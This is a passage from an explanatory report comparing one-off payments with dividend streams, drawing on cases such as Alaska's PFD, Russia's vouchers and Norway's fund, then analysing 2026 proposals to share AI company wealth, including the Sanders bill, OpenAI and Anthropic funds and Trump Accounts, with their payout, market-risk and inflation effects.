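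In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the state's stream of dividends with a final lump sum of $10,000 to each eligible resident. According to the Wrangell Sentinel's *Walker’s $10K final PFD a plausible political proposal*, the next year's applicants would have voted on the idea, and Walker would have sent a bill to the legislature if most had said yes. Walker and his running mate, Randy Hoffbeck, stressed in *A PFD proposal, not a mandate* that the fund would remain intact.

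Whether $10,000 is a fair price depends on what people expect from politicians. A guaranteed $1,000 a year forever is worth $20,000 at 5% interest. If there is also a one-in-twenty chance each year that the state abolishes the dividend, the expected value falls to about $9,500, so the offer is slightly generous. But a resident who thinks the state owes $3,900 a year would see the offer as giving up $78,000. Someone about to leave Alaska is better off taking the cash in either case. A child born the year after the buyout would get nothing.

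The buyout also could not have bound later politicians. The fund would still have existed, so a candidate could have promised to bring the dividend back. In *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer* (2026), Larry Persily, an Alaskan columnist, complains that candidates promise larger dividends every election year. Walker did not win the election.

### Payments and funds elsewhere

Alaska's experience shows that a payment can continue while inflation reduces its value, or shrink while the fund behind it does well. The table therefore reports these outcomes separately, rather than only whether each payment lasted.

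| Case | Did payments continue? | Did they keep their value? | What became of the fund or asset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, dividend since 1982 | Yes | No | Principal intact, about $83 billion in all |
| Alberta, single payment in 2006 | Never intended to | Up to each recipient | Separate savings fund continued |
| Iran, monthly transfers from 2010 | Yes | No, lost over four fifths by 2020 | No fund |
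| Mongolia, mineral payments 2010–12 | No | Ended too soon to matter | Spent in advance of revenue |
| Britain, Child Trust Fund | Not for children born after 2010 | Depended on investments | Existing accounts kept |
| Norway, oil fund | No personal payments | – | About $2 trillion |
| Russia, vouchers 1992–94 | Never intended to | Fell steeply at first | Shares concentrated in few hands |

These cases cannot show which form lasts longer in general. They differ in wealth, political system, size of payment and source of money, and there are only one or two of each form. They are also famous, so schemes that failed quietly may be missing. Most importantly, several payments shrank or stopped when revenue fell, which could have happened whatever their form. A single case can still disprove a claim that something always happens.

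Alberta made the simplest payment. In early 2006, when oil and gas revenue was high, the Canadian province sent almost every resident C$400, at a total cost of about C$1.4 billion. No later government tried to recover the money or made the payment regular, so recipients kept the full amount they were promised but had no claim to a share of the next boom.

In Iran, inflation cut the value of a public payment without any vote to reduce it. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of fuel and other subsidized goods, and to compensate began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, then about $45 at the official exchange rate. The payment was popular, and when the government asked better-off people to give it up in 2014, only a few percent did. But the amount stayed the same while prices rose, often by more than 20% a year. At that rate a fixed payment loses half its value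 in about four years. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this kind of erosion "drift", in which a policy stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effect. Recipients protected the payment for more than a decade without getting it raised to match prices, until the government introduced much larger payments for most people in 2022.

Mongolia's universal payments lasted about two and a half years and ended because the state could not afford them. Before the 2008 election, both main parties promised every citizen a large cash share of the country's mineral wealth. The government began paying people from a new Human Development Fund in 2010, and by 2011 the payment was 21,000 tögrög a month, about $17. Much of the money came from advances on mines that had yet to produce much revenue. The universal payments stopped in mid-2012, around the time of the next election, and a smaller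 benefit for children replaced them. Although the whole population had received the payments, there was not enough resistance to save them.

Britain's baby bonds, which Ackerman and Alstott thought could win early support, became the Child Trust Fund. For each child born from September 2002, the government put at least £250, or £500 for poorer families, into an investment account that matured at 18. In 2010, a new government facing a large deficit stopped the payments for children born from January 2011. No account would mature until September 2020, so no young adult had yet benefited, and the children who would lose out had not been born. Both opening arguments hold here. The government let children keep their existing accounts and the money it had paid into them, and the scheme ended for lack of recipients who could vote.

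Norway's oil fund has lasted without paying citizens a dividend, so a fund does not always need one to protect it. The country made its first deposit of oil revenue in 1996, and the fund is now worth around $350,000 per inhabitant. A budget guideline lets governments spend about 3% of the fund's value a year, which Norwegians receive through public services and lower taxes. At that rate, a family of four benefits by about $42,000 a year. The Hoover Institution, an American research centre, notes that politicians still argue over which companies the fund should own. Norway may owe its restraint to cross-party agreement and trust in government that other countries would find hard to copy.

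US Social Security shows, by contrast, that a stream of payments can outlast its fund if voters are willing to keep paying for it. Under the 1935 law, the government was to build a large reserve from payroll taxes. According to the Hoover Institution, business groups and some supporters of the programme feared giving Washington so much financial power, and within four years Congress had largely abandoned the plan and was paying pensions out of current taxes. The pensions have still lasted for more than eighty years, and since the 1970s they have risen automatically with prices.

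### Russia's vouchers

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens a claim on capital and let them sell it at once. From October 1992 every citizen, including children, could collect a privatization voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles, and nearly all did. Holders could bid for shares in state enterprises, hand the voucher to an investment fund or sell it for cash. The vouchers expired in mid-1994.

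Ten thousand roubles was about a month's average wage when the programme began. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, destroying people's savings, and few could judge what a share in a Soviet factory was worth. Many people who were short of cash, including pensioners, sold their vouchers to dealers at markets and metro stations. Estimates of the share of vouchers sold vary, but are typically a quarter to a third. In the first half of 1993 a voucher fetched as little as 4,000 roubles, by then only a few dollars, before recovering to around $20. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised the government, calculated that at such prices all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, about as much as one large American food company.

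Some people who did not sell their vouchers also ended up with little. Managers and workers could buy 51% of their own enterprise before outsiders could bid, and about three quarters of enterprises chose this option. By 1994 insiders owned around two thirds of the typical privatized firm. Managers then bought out workers, some of whom had gone months without wages. Many of the investment funds that had collected vouchers from the public failed or disappeared.

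Ownership became much more concentrated after the vouchers expired. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged large stakes in oil and metals companies as security. When it did not repay, the banks sold the stakes, often to their own associates, in auctions with little real competition. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky later found that 22 business groups controlled about 40% of sales in the industries they examined in 2003. Vouchers contributed to this concentration by letting insiders and dealers buy up shares cheaply, but the most valuable stakes were sold through the loan scheme, which used no vouchers.

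Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny defended the right to sell. An owner of one share in a million has neither the power nor the incentive to remove a bad manager, so they wanted outside investors to be able to build up large stakes. They also thought it fair that someone who needed food more than shares should be able to get cash, and a ban on sales would probably have created a black market with even lower prices. Above all, they wanted speed, because the reformers feared that communists might return to power and wanted to move enterprises out of the ministries' control first. By mid-1994, more than 14,000 medium and large enterprises had passed into mostly private ownership. No later government reversed the programme as a whole, although the state took back some of the most valuable companies, including the main assets of the oil producer Yukos.

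That defence holds by the reformers' own standard, because they cared more about ending state control than about keeping ownership equal. As a way to share wealth, the programme failed within a few years. A ban on sales might not have saved it, since industrial output roughly halved during the 1990s and most firms paid no dividends. Someone who exchanged a voucher for shares in an ordinary factory could easily have ended up with less than a neighbour who sold theirs. The few who got shares in the gas company Gazprom did far better, but choosing it took information or luck.

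Alaskans all share in one diversified fund, so nobody has to pick a company. They also can't sign their dividends over to anyone but a government agency. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, the state imposed this restriction by regulation in 1989 and by statute in 1992. An Alaskan who is desperate for cash can spend this year's dividend within a day but will still qualify for next year's, at whatever amount the legislature sets.

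## What the AI proposals would pay, and in what form

Most proposals for sharing AI wealth explain how a fund would raise money in much more detail than how it would pay people. This was already true of *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that become enormous relative to the world economy.

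### Two early plans

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrated the promise with brackets like those of an income tax. A company would give away nothing from profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, the total output of all countries. It would give 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion in a year would owe $209 billion, nearly all of it from the 20% bracket, or about $26 for each of 8 billion people.

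The promise would cost companies little when they made it, because most would never earn that much, and it might win them goodwill from employees, governments and the public. O'Keefe and colleagues also argued that the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, would let directors agree to it. They discussed criteria for distributing the money and possible channels, such as a trust, but did not choose between a single payment and a regular income. They meant the money to benefit all of humanity, while nearly every later plan would pay only Americans.

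Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Two yearly taxes would finance the fund. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment, partly in dollars and partly in shares. Altman estimated that the yearly payment would reach about $13,500 per adult after ten years if companies and land rose in value as he expected.

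In the essay, Altman also wanted to stop people from selling future payments or borrowing against them, and suggested that the government make such deals unenforceable. Alaska restricts its dividend in a similar way.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with a set of policy proposals that included a Public Wealth Fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the fund's aim of giving every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund's returns could go directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The company had received more than 400 responses by June.

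That month, industry sources were discussing voluntary donations of 1% to 5% of each company's stock, according to Fortune (2026). Quartz (2026) summarizes a more definite version that the Financial Times reported in early July, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large AI companies would each put 5% of their stock into a government fund modelled on Alaska's. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree.

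A single transfer of 5% is about what Altman's 2021 tax would have collected from a company in its first two years. Because the tax would have continued, the original owners would have kept about 78% of the company after ten years and about half after 27. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at $850 billion, so 5% of the company is worth $42.5 billion, or $125 for each American. A fund that kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year could give each person about $6 a year.

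Stakes in other companies would add to this. Sanders estimates that a 50% stake in all the companies he counts would be worth $7 trillion, but a 5% stake in the same companies would pay each person only about $100 a year. The published descriptions also omit how payouts would be set, how often they would be made and whether children would qualify. A citizen's "stake" could be a share in their own name, or only an expectation that the government will pay them something.

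### Anthropic's proposals and its own fund

Anthropic ties large public payments to the level of unemployment. Its June 2026 policy framework covers unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level, when the actual rate was 4.3% (Fortune, 2026). At 10%, the company's priority is more generous unemployment insurance. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* turns to basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity only in the worst case, where the company admits it is less sure of the right answers.

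Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a basic income might become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He would pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). This would be a stream of payments, paid from tax revenue rather than from a fund. He named no amount.

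Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund, which overstates the company's position. Anthropic's earlier list of policy ideas includes such funds only for scenarios with dramatic job losses, and the company says there that the proposals are not necessarily its own.

In October the company announced its own fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board could add another 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". This could mean that each step is 50% higher than the one before, or that each step adds half of the original baseline. If the company's value grew to ten times the baseline, it would pass five steps on the first reading and the fund could reach 15%, while on the second it would pass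 eighteen and the fund could reach 41%.

The initial 5% of Anthropic's shares was worth $75 billion to $100 billion, or $220 to $290 per American, at the valuations that *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) cites from reports of the company's planned stock market listing. However, Anthropic has not promised to pay everyone. It mentions large donations to charities and "direct distributions to specific populations" as possibilities, and gives displaced workers as an example of people the fund might help. On 26 October, *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (EconoTimes, 2026) described the beneficiaries and governance as still undecided.

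Anthropic would wholly own the fund, which would be a limited liability company rather than a charity. Anthropic says this makes it easier to switch between kinds of giving. Brady (2026), in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?*, objects that it also lets Anthropic's leaders use the money as they see fit. A displaced worker who received monthly payments from the fund would have no obvious legal claim to the next one. Alaskans have stronger protection because their legislature at least has to settle the dividend in public each year.

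### Trump Accounts

The United States already gives some children a small grant of capital through Trump Accounts, investment accounts that Congress created in 2025 and the president launched in July 2026. Any American under 18 can have one, and the Treasury puts $1,000 into the account of every child born from 2025 to 2028, according to Pirate Wires. The hedge fund manager Brad Gerstner came up with the idea after one of his sons asked why other children didn't have accounts like the ones Gerstner had opened for him and his brother, according to Skift's *Brad Gerstner on ‘Trump Accounts’ and the Travel Leaders*.

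The child owns the account but can't withdraw money before the year they turn 18. After that, the rules resemble those of a retirement account. Withdrawals are mostly taxable, and there is usually a 10% penalty before the age of 59½, with exceptions such as education and a first home. The holder can choose at 18 whether to withdraw the money, but the penalties give them a reason to leave it invested, so the account is neither a simple lump sum nor a stream.

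At a return of 5% a year, the Treasury's $1,000 grant would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years, around 3% of the $80,000 stake that Ackerman and Alstott proposed. The grants also have the political weakness of Britain's Child Trust Fund. Children born after 2028 will not receive them unless Congress renews the program, and the first recipients will not turn 18 until 2043.

Private donors have begun to add to the accounts. Michael and Susan Dell gave $6.25 billion in December 2025, or $250 each for 25 million children. On 30 September 2026 the Treasury changed its rules to let individuals donate company stock. Brady points out that donors can deduct the full market value of their shares without paying tax on the gains, so donating stock costs a founder less than selling it and donating the cash.

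Elon Musk announced on 19 October that he would give every American child one share of SpaceX in 2027. Crosby and Sims (2026), in *Beware of AI billionaires bearing gifts*, value the gift at about $146 a child and $10.5 billion in all. They note that Musk had not said exactly when he would give the shares or whether everyone under 18 would get one. Under the new rules, the account must hold donated stock for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first. Until then, a parent who thinks SpaceX is overvalued could not exchange the share for an index fund. Brady adds that families cannot refuse particular stocks, even if a parent's job forbids owning them.

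Peter Diamandis, an investor and writer, prefers gifts of this kind to a monthly cheque because "a paycheck gets spent" while shares compound. But money paid in either form can grow if people leave it invested. The lottery winners in the American tax records saved most of their prizes though no rule required it, and an 18-year-old who sells their shares gets no further growth from them. Diamandis also calculates that Musk's gift and Anthropic's initial 5% together amount to about two days of American wages and benefits.

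Trump Accounts leave out the adults whose jobs AI might take. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes a counterpart that would give adults a stake in technology stocks. Gerstner also proposed in July 2026 that AI companies voluntarily give up equity.

### What the Sanders bill would require

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) goes furthest. It would require each covered company to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million for no payment, so an investor who had owned 10% of the company would own 5%. Whenever the company issued more shares, even to pay its employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number.

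The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI activities, whether or not it makes a profit. These activities include running AI data centres, making chips for them, building advanced robots, and developing or selling AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The threshold is low enough to reach many smaller suppliers, although Sanders's summary describes a tax on the largest AI companies. The tax has no phase-in, so a company with $201 million in AI sales would owe half its stock, while one with $199 million would owe nothing. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate it from their AI business, and the tax would then apply only to the AI part.

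A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Members would serve five years and could not own stock in the companies, and no more than four could belong to the same party. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block an ordinary shareholder resolution but would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

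#### The yearly payout

Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average month-end market value for that year, less running costs. The bill provides for direct payments "to the American people" and for health care, education, housing and a healthy environment, but it does not set how much goes to each. The payment of about $1,030 a person assumes that Congress spends the full amount on cash. If Congress spent half on services, each person would get about $515, and it could also spend everything on services and pay no cash. Alaska's legislature has had to choose between cash and services every year since 2018, and it has usually put services ahead of the dividend.

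The bill also leaves a gap between the payout and the cash available for it. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and under the bill no payment can require the fund to sell shares. If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their share price, the fund would receive only $70 billion, or about $206 a person. The commission could presumably sell shares to make up the difference, but then the public would no longer own half. Some of the companies have no profits to pay out as dividends. OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*.

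The table sets out what an individual would receive under each plan. The amounts per American assume a population of 340 million.

| Plan | Who would hold the shares | What each person would get | Could they sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund, 2021 | The fund, then citizens | Cash and shares every year, estimated at $13,500 per adult after ten years | Not the right to future payments |
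| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, 2026 | A public fund | Not stated; 5% of OpenAI is worth $125 per American | Not stated |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 2026 | A company owned by Anthropic | Undecided; the first 5% is worth $220–290 per American | Undecided |
| Trump Account | The child | $1,000 if born 2025–28 | Yes, but no withdrawals before the year they turn 18 |
| Musk's SpaceX gift, for 2027 | The child | One share, about $146 | After five years or the year they turn 17 |
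| Sanders bill, 2026 | A fund in the Treasury | Up to about $1,030 a year, if Congress approves | No, there is no personal claim |

### Where the White House and Congress stand

In June 2026 President Donald Trump began speaking in favour of a public stake, an idea Altman had been promoting to the administration for about a year. On 5 June Trump told reporters that it would make Americans partners in the AI revolution and "make 'em rich" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). On 10 June he said the public would become "very rich" and that he thought the companies would agree, but executives had reportedly not yet received invitations to the meeting he had planned with them (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*, 2026). "Very rich" would be a large exaggeration if the companies gave up no more than 5%, as the industry preferred.

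Two members of Trump's cabinet disagreed about what form the payments should take. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use company equity to fund Trump Accounts, as Fortune (2026) reported on 18 June, citing Semafor. The fund could pay everyone a yearly dividend, whereas the accounts would give children capital that they could not touch for years.

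The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). On 21 October Trump made a different suggestion, that companies building data centres should pay a "dividend" to the host community or its residents. Diamandis wrote on 2 November that Trump had not yet issued an executive order on this or named an amount. Such a payment would depend on where people live, so most Americans might get nothing.

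When the Sanders bill appeared in June, Stan considered it unlikely to pass Congress. Quartz notes that voluntary contributions might also need legislation, because the government would have to set up a fund to hold the shares and a way to pay people from it.

Public worry about AI is easier to document than support for any of these plans. Diamandis cites a Pew survey in which 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two years. Someone who expects job losses might want monthly payments, retraining, slower development or no government involvement at all. The Alaskan polls showed how much answers depend on the alternatives offered. A useful poll on an AI fund would ask people to choose between cash and services and state the cost to shareholders, many of whom own these companies through their pensions.

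### Objections to public stakes

#### Legality

The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders may challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. They could argue that taking half a company's stock seizes property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. They could also call it a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The bill describes the transfer as an excise tax on AI activity, and excise taxes need only be uniform across the country. A court would have to decide whether a tax measured by the company's whole value counts as an excise tax.

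Two law professors had earlier proposed the same basic method, a tax that companies would pay in stock instead of cash, according to The Financial Express. This would let the public acquire shares without spending public money. A tax smaller than 50% would raise some of the same legal questions, but a court might find it easier to accept.

Gifts avoid most of these problems because they are voluntary. But directors who donate 5% of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might have to justify it to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues' argument for the Windfall Clause, that goodwill is worth something to the company, would help them. Anthropic is avoiding part of the risk by asking its stockholders first. The government's stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel is a weak precedent, since Intel received federal money in exchange.

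#### Dilution and investment

A company that sells new shares at their market price dilutes its owners but gets cash in return. Under the Sanders bill, existing owners would lose half the value of their holdings and the company would gain nothing. The bill's justification is that AI models were built on books, art, computer code and other work by millions of people whom the companies did not pay. That is an argument for giving the public some share, but not for setting the share at half, or for requiring chipmakers and robot manufacturers to give up as much as companies that train language models.

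The rule on later share issues could do more harm than the first transfer. Suppose a covered company is worth $100 billion, the Treasury owns half, and the company wants to raise $10 billion from new investors. The investors need shares worth $10 billion to break even, and the company must give the Treasury the same number free. The company is then worth $110 billion, of which the Treasury holds $55 billion and the new investors $10 billion. The earlier private owners are left with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before, so they have a strong reason to borrow instead or to invest less. AI companies are spending heavily on data centres, and more debt would make them more fragile. A one-off transfer of 5% would not have this effect.

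The opposite worry is that public ownership would end up protecting the companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg 2026) discusses the objection that a government stake in money-losing firms resembles a bailout. This objection is serious if the government pays for its shares. It doesn't apply in the same way to donated shares, although a government that had promised voters a dividend might still be reluctant to let the companies fail. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue them, but Congress could still use other money.

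#### A regulator that owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI company gains financially when the company grows. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. With that money at stake, officials might hesitate to delay a dangerous product or break up a monopoly. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

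A small stake probably changes the government's incentives less than this suggests. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it gains when AI companies prosper. A 2% stake would add little to that gain, but a 50% stake would add a lot. Alaska's experience also gives some reason to doubt that a dividend makes voters loyal to the industry that paid for it. In the 2017 survey, Alaskans much preferred cutting the oil companies' tax credits to halving the dividend. But Alaska's fund is diversified, so its dividend doesn't depend mainly on oil companies' profits. A dividend from AI shares alone would give recipients more reason to side with AI companies.

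Sanders wants the public stake to restrain the companies. Under his bill, the commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, but not high returns. Its board members could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests. This answers the objection about the commission, but it creates a conflict with the people waiting for their dividend. If the commission blocked an unsafe product and the fund lost a tenth of its value, a payment of $1,030 would eventually fall to about $927. Legislators who heard complaints about the smaller payment could pressure the next commissioners.

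Critics of public ownership worry about giving the government control of AI companies. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the Sanders proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The law professor Jeremy Bearer-Friend replies, according to the Financial Express, that a tax paid in stock would not give the government a controlling stake. This is convincing for a 5% stake but less so for a 50% stake with board seats. Non-voting shares would remove most of the concern, but also Sanders's means of influencing what the companies do.

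Giving the shares directly to individuals would keep the votes and the dividends away from officials. Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, complains that the plans of Altman and Sanders leave the equity "parked" with the government. People with shares in their own accounts do not have to wait for Congress to approve a payment. But without limits on selling, many people might sell early and cheaply, as Russians did with their vouchers. Trump Accounts deal with this by locking up the money during childhood, so a family behind on its rent cannot use it.

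## How fund size, market risk and fast growth change the choice

The trials and lotteries paid too few people to affect share prices or a whole country's cost of living. A payment to 340 million Americans out of AI wealth could affect both, and its size would depend on the value of one industry's shares. No trial has tested these conditions, so most of this section relies on models and arithmetic.

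### When share prices fall

A payout rule can use the fund's value today or its average over several years. If a fund pays a share *s* of its average value over five years to *N* people, each of them receives:

Payment = *s* × (*V*₁ + *V*₂ + *V*₃ + *V*₄ + *V*₅)/(5*N*)

Each *V* is the fund's value in one of those years. If *s* is 5% and the fund holds steady at $7 trillion, the payment is about $1,030. Suppose AI shares then halve in value, and the fund falls to $3.5 trillion and stays there.

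| Year after the fall | Rule based on current value | Rule based on five-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $515 | $926 |
| 2 | $515 | $824 |
| 3 | $515 | $721 |
| 4 | $515 | $618 |
| 5 | $515 | $515 |

The averaging rule gives households four years to adjust by drawing more from the fund. Over the five years, it pays each person about $1,030 more than the current-value rule does, for a total of $350 billion, or a tenth of what is left in the fund. The extra payments do little harm if prices recover soon, but otherwise they leave later recipients with a smaller fund to share.

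The Sanders bill would average month-end values within a single year. If shares halved at the start of January, that year's payment would be $515, and if they halved at the end of June, about $770. Alaska smooths far more. Its draw depends on the first five of the preceding six fiscal years, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*, so the latest year doesn't count. The draw rose from $2.7 billion in fiscal 2019 to $3.8 billion in fiscal 2026 without falling in any year. The rule smooths the amount legislators can spend but not the dividend, because they still decide how much goes to residents.

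Averaging doesn't make a payout rate sustainable if the rate is too high. A 5% draw is sustainable only if the fund earns 5% plus inflation. Alaska's fund earned 5.18% in the year to June 2023, below its goal of 7.97%, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings*.

A halving is not an extreme assumption. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates that in an "AI correction", the shares in Norway's oil fund, which invests worldwide, would lose 53% of their value. The whole fund would lose less, 35%, because its bonds would gain value. Sanders's fund would start with only AI shares, so it would have no bonds to offset the losses. AI shares fell sharply in June and July 2026, though many had rebounded by August, according to the German broadcaster DW.

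Nicolai Tangen, who runs the Norwegian fund, described a worse case in *The Finance Speech* (2026). In a crash like the one in the 1930s, shares might lose at least 80%. Norway's spending guideline would then allow about 290 billion kroner a year instead of 579 billion. At the same time, tax revenue could fall and more people could claim unemployment benefit. A government in that position would have strong reasons to keep the fund's money for services and cut the dividend first.

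The form of payment determines who bears the loss:

| What people have when AI shares halve | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Cash from shares the fund sold earlier | The investors who bought the shares |
| Shares in their own accounts | Each holder, whose $20,600 becomes $10,300 |
| A dividend based on current value | Everyone who receives the dividend, at once |
| A dividend based on a five-year average | Present recipients gradually, and later ones through a smaller fund |
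| A fixed dividend of $1,030 | Later recipients, or taxpayers if they top up the fund |

In the last row, a fund of $3.5 trillion that earned 5% a year and kept paying $1,030 would run out in about 14 years. If people hold shares in their own accounts, those who can wait may recover their losses, but someone who has just lost a job may have to sell while prices are low.

The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) quotes Sanders as saying that the public is "not going to lose any money" if the bubble bursts. That is true in the sense that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but a family of four that had budgeted on $4,120 a year would still be short if it got $2,060.

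### What AI shares insure people against

There is also an argument for tying the payment to AI companies despite the risk. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, treat public ownership of AI shares as insurance against uncertainty about how far AI will go. If progress stalls, the shares earn little, but most people still have their jobs. If AI takes over most work, wages and the revenue from taxing them fall, while the shares probably rise. A payment tied to the shares' value is therefore largest when people need it most. A cash grant of $20,600 is the same size in both cases, unless the recipient invests it in AI shares.

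The insurance could fail in some cases. A crash could set off a recession in which people lose their jobs and dividends together, as in Tangen's example. AI could also replace many workers while competition keeps AI companies' profits low, so that the gains go to customers and to businesses that use AI cheaply. A fund of AI shares would then pay little to the people who had lost their jobs. A fund that owned shares in every large company would protect them better in that case, though it would gain less if AI companies captured most of the profits. Countries without large AI companies would have to buy foreign shares to get this insurance.

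### Turning a whole fund into cash

To pay everyone $20,600 at once, the fund would have to sell all its shares or borrow against them. Under the Sanders bill, private investors would own the other half of the companies, also worth $7 trillion. They would have to double their holdings to buy the public's half, and they would do that only at a lower price. Each 10% off the average sale price would reduce the lump sum by about $2,060. The lower price would also reduce the value of the shares that pension funds and other savers already hold.

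Nobody knows how far prices would fall, because nobody has sold a holding like this. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimate that each dollar investors move into or out of the US stock market changes its total value by about five dollars. Their estimate comes from much smaller flows and can't be extrapolated to $7 trillion, but it suggests that a quick sale would be very expensive.

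The pressure on prices would ease if recipients used their cash to buy shares. Many might, since American lottery winners saved most of their prizes. But then the government could hand out the shares instead, and only people who wanted cash would need to sell.

The government could borrow to pay the lump sum instead of selling the fund's shares, but the public would still bear the risk that the shares fall. Borrowing $7 trillion at 5% would cost $350 billion a year in interest, the whole of the fund's payout, so the public would be exchanging its dividend for the lump sum. If the shares then lost half their value, the debt would exceed the fund by about $10,300 a person.

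Streams can lead to the same trouble if a government promises too much. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which income shifts from workers to owners of capital. When the simulated government promised a universal income but taxed too little, its debt grew without limit because the interest rate exceeded the growth rate. Governments that taxed enough stayed solvent and used their surpluses to build up a fund of shares. Solvency depended much less on whether households or the state owned the capital. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that the economy always produces at full capacity.

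The effect of a universal stream on share prices is also hard to predict. *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (Weston, 2026) models a basic income that comes out of wages. In the model, a larger basic income always moves labour market participation in the same direction, but it can move the stock market up or down.

### Prices when everyone has more to spend

If everyone receives money and the supply of goods doesn't grow, prices rise and the payment buys less. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports the best experiment on this. GiveDirectly paid about $1,000, in three instalments over eight months, to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The researchers randomly varied how many villages in each area received money, and surveyed market prices every month. In the peak year, the payments came to about 16% of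 the treated areas' output.

Prices rose by 0.1% on average and by less than 1% even when payments were at their highest. Households that received nothing spent 13% more than they otherwise would have, mainly because they earned more in wages. Each dollar paid added about $2.50 to local output, with a wide margin of error.

Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses had slack. One person ran the typical shop or mill and saw about two customers an hour, so the business could serve more without hiring or raising prices. It also helped that the money came from foreign donors, so no Kenyan had to pay tax or sell assets to provide it. Traders could also bring in goods from the rest of the country, which had no extra money to spend. In the most remote markets, prices rose slightly more for goods that are hard to transport. If a whole country receives money at once, it has no neighbouring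 region without extra money to supply it with goods.

The American pandemic payments are closer to a national lump sum. Three rounds in 2020 and 2021 gave most adults up to $3,200 in total. People told the economists Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber that they had spent about 40% of the first payment and used the rest for savings and debts. Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared the United States with other rich countries and estimated that all government pandemic support may have added about three percentage points to American inflation by the end of 2021. The cheques were a minority of that support. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the early surge in inflation to energy prices, food prices and shortages, so the cheques' own effect remains in dispute.

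An AI lump sum would be more than six times as large per adult, and children would get it too. If people spent 40% of $20,600 within a few months, they would add $2.8 trillion to demand, about 9% of a year's US output. Spending only a tenth would still add $700 billion. The yearly dividend would add $350 billion, or about 1% of output, even if people spent all of it. The central bank would probably respond to a surge in spending by raising interest rates, which would lower the price of any shares the fund still had to sell.

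AI could ease the problem by making goods and services cheap to produce, but it can't produce more land where people want to live. A universal lump sum could therefore raise house prices even in a very productive economy.

### Why fast growth makes early money attractive

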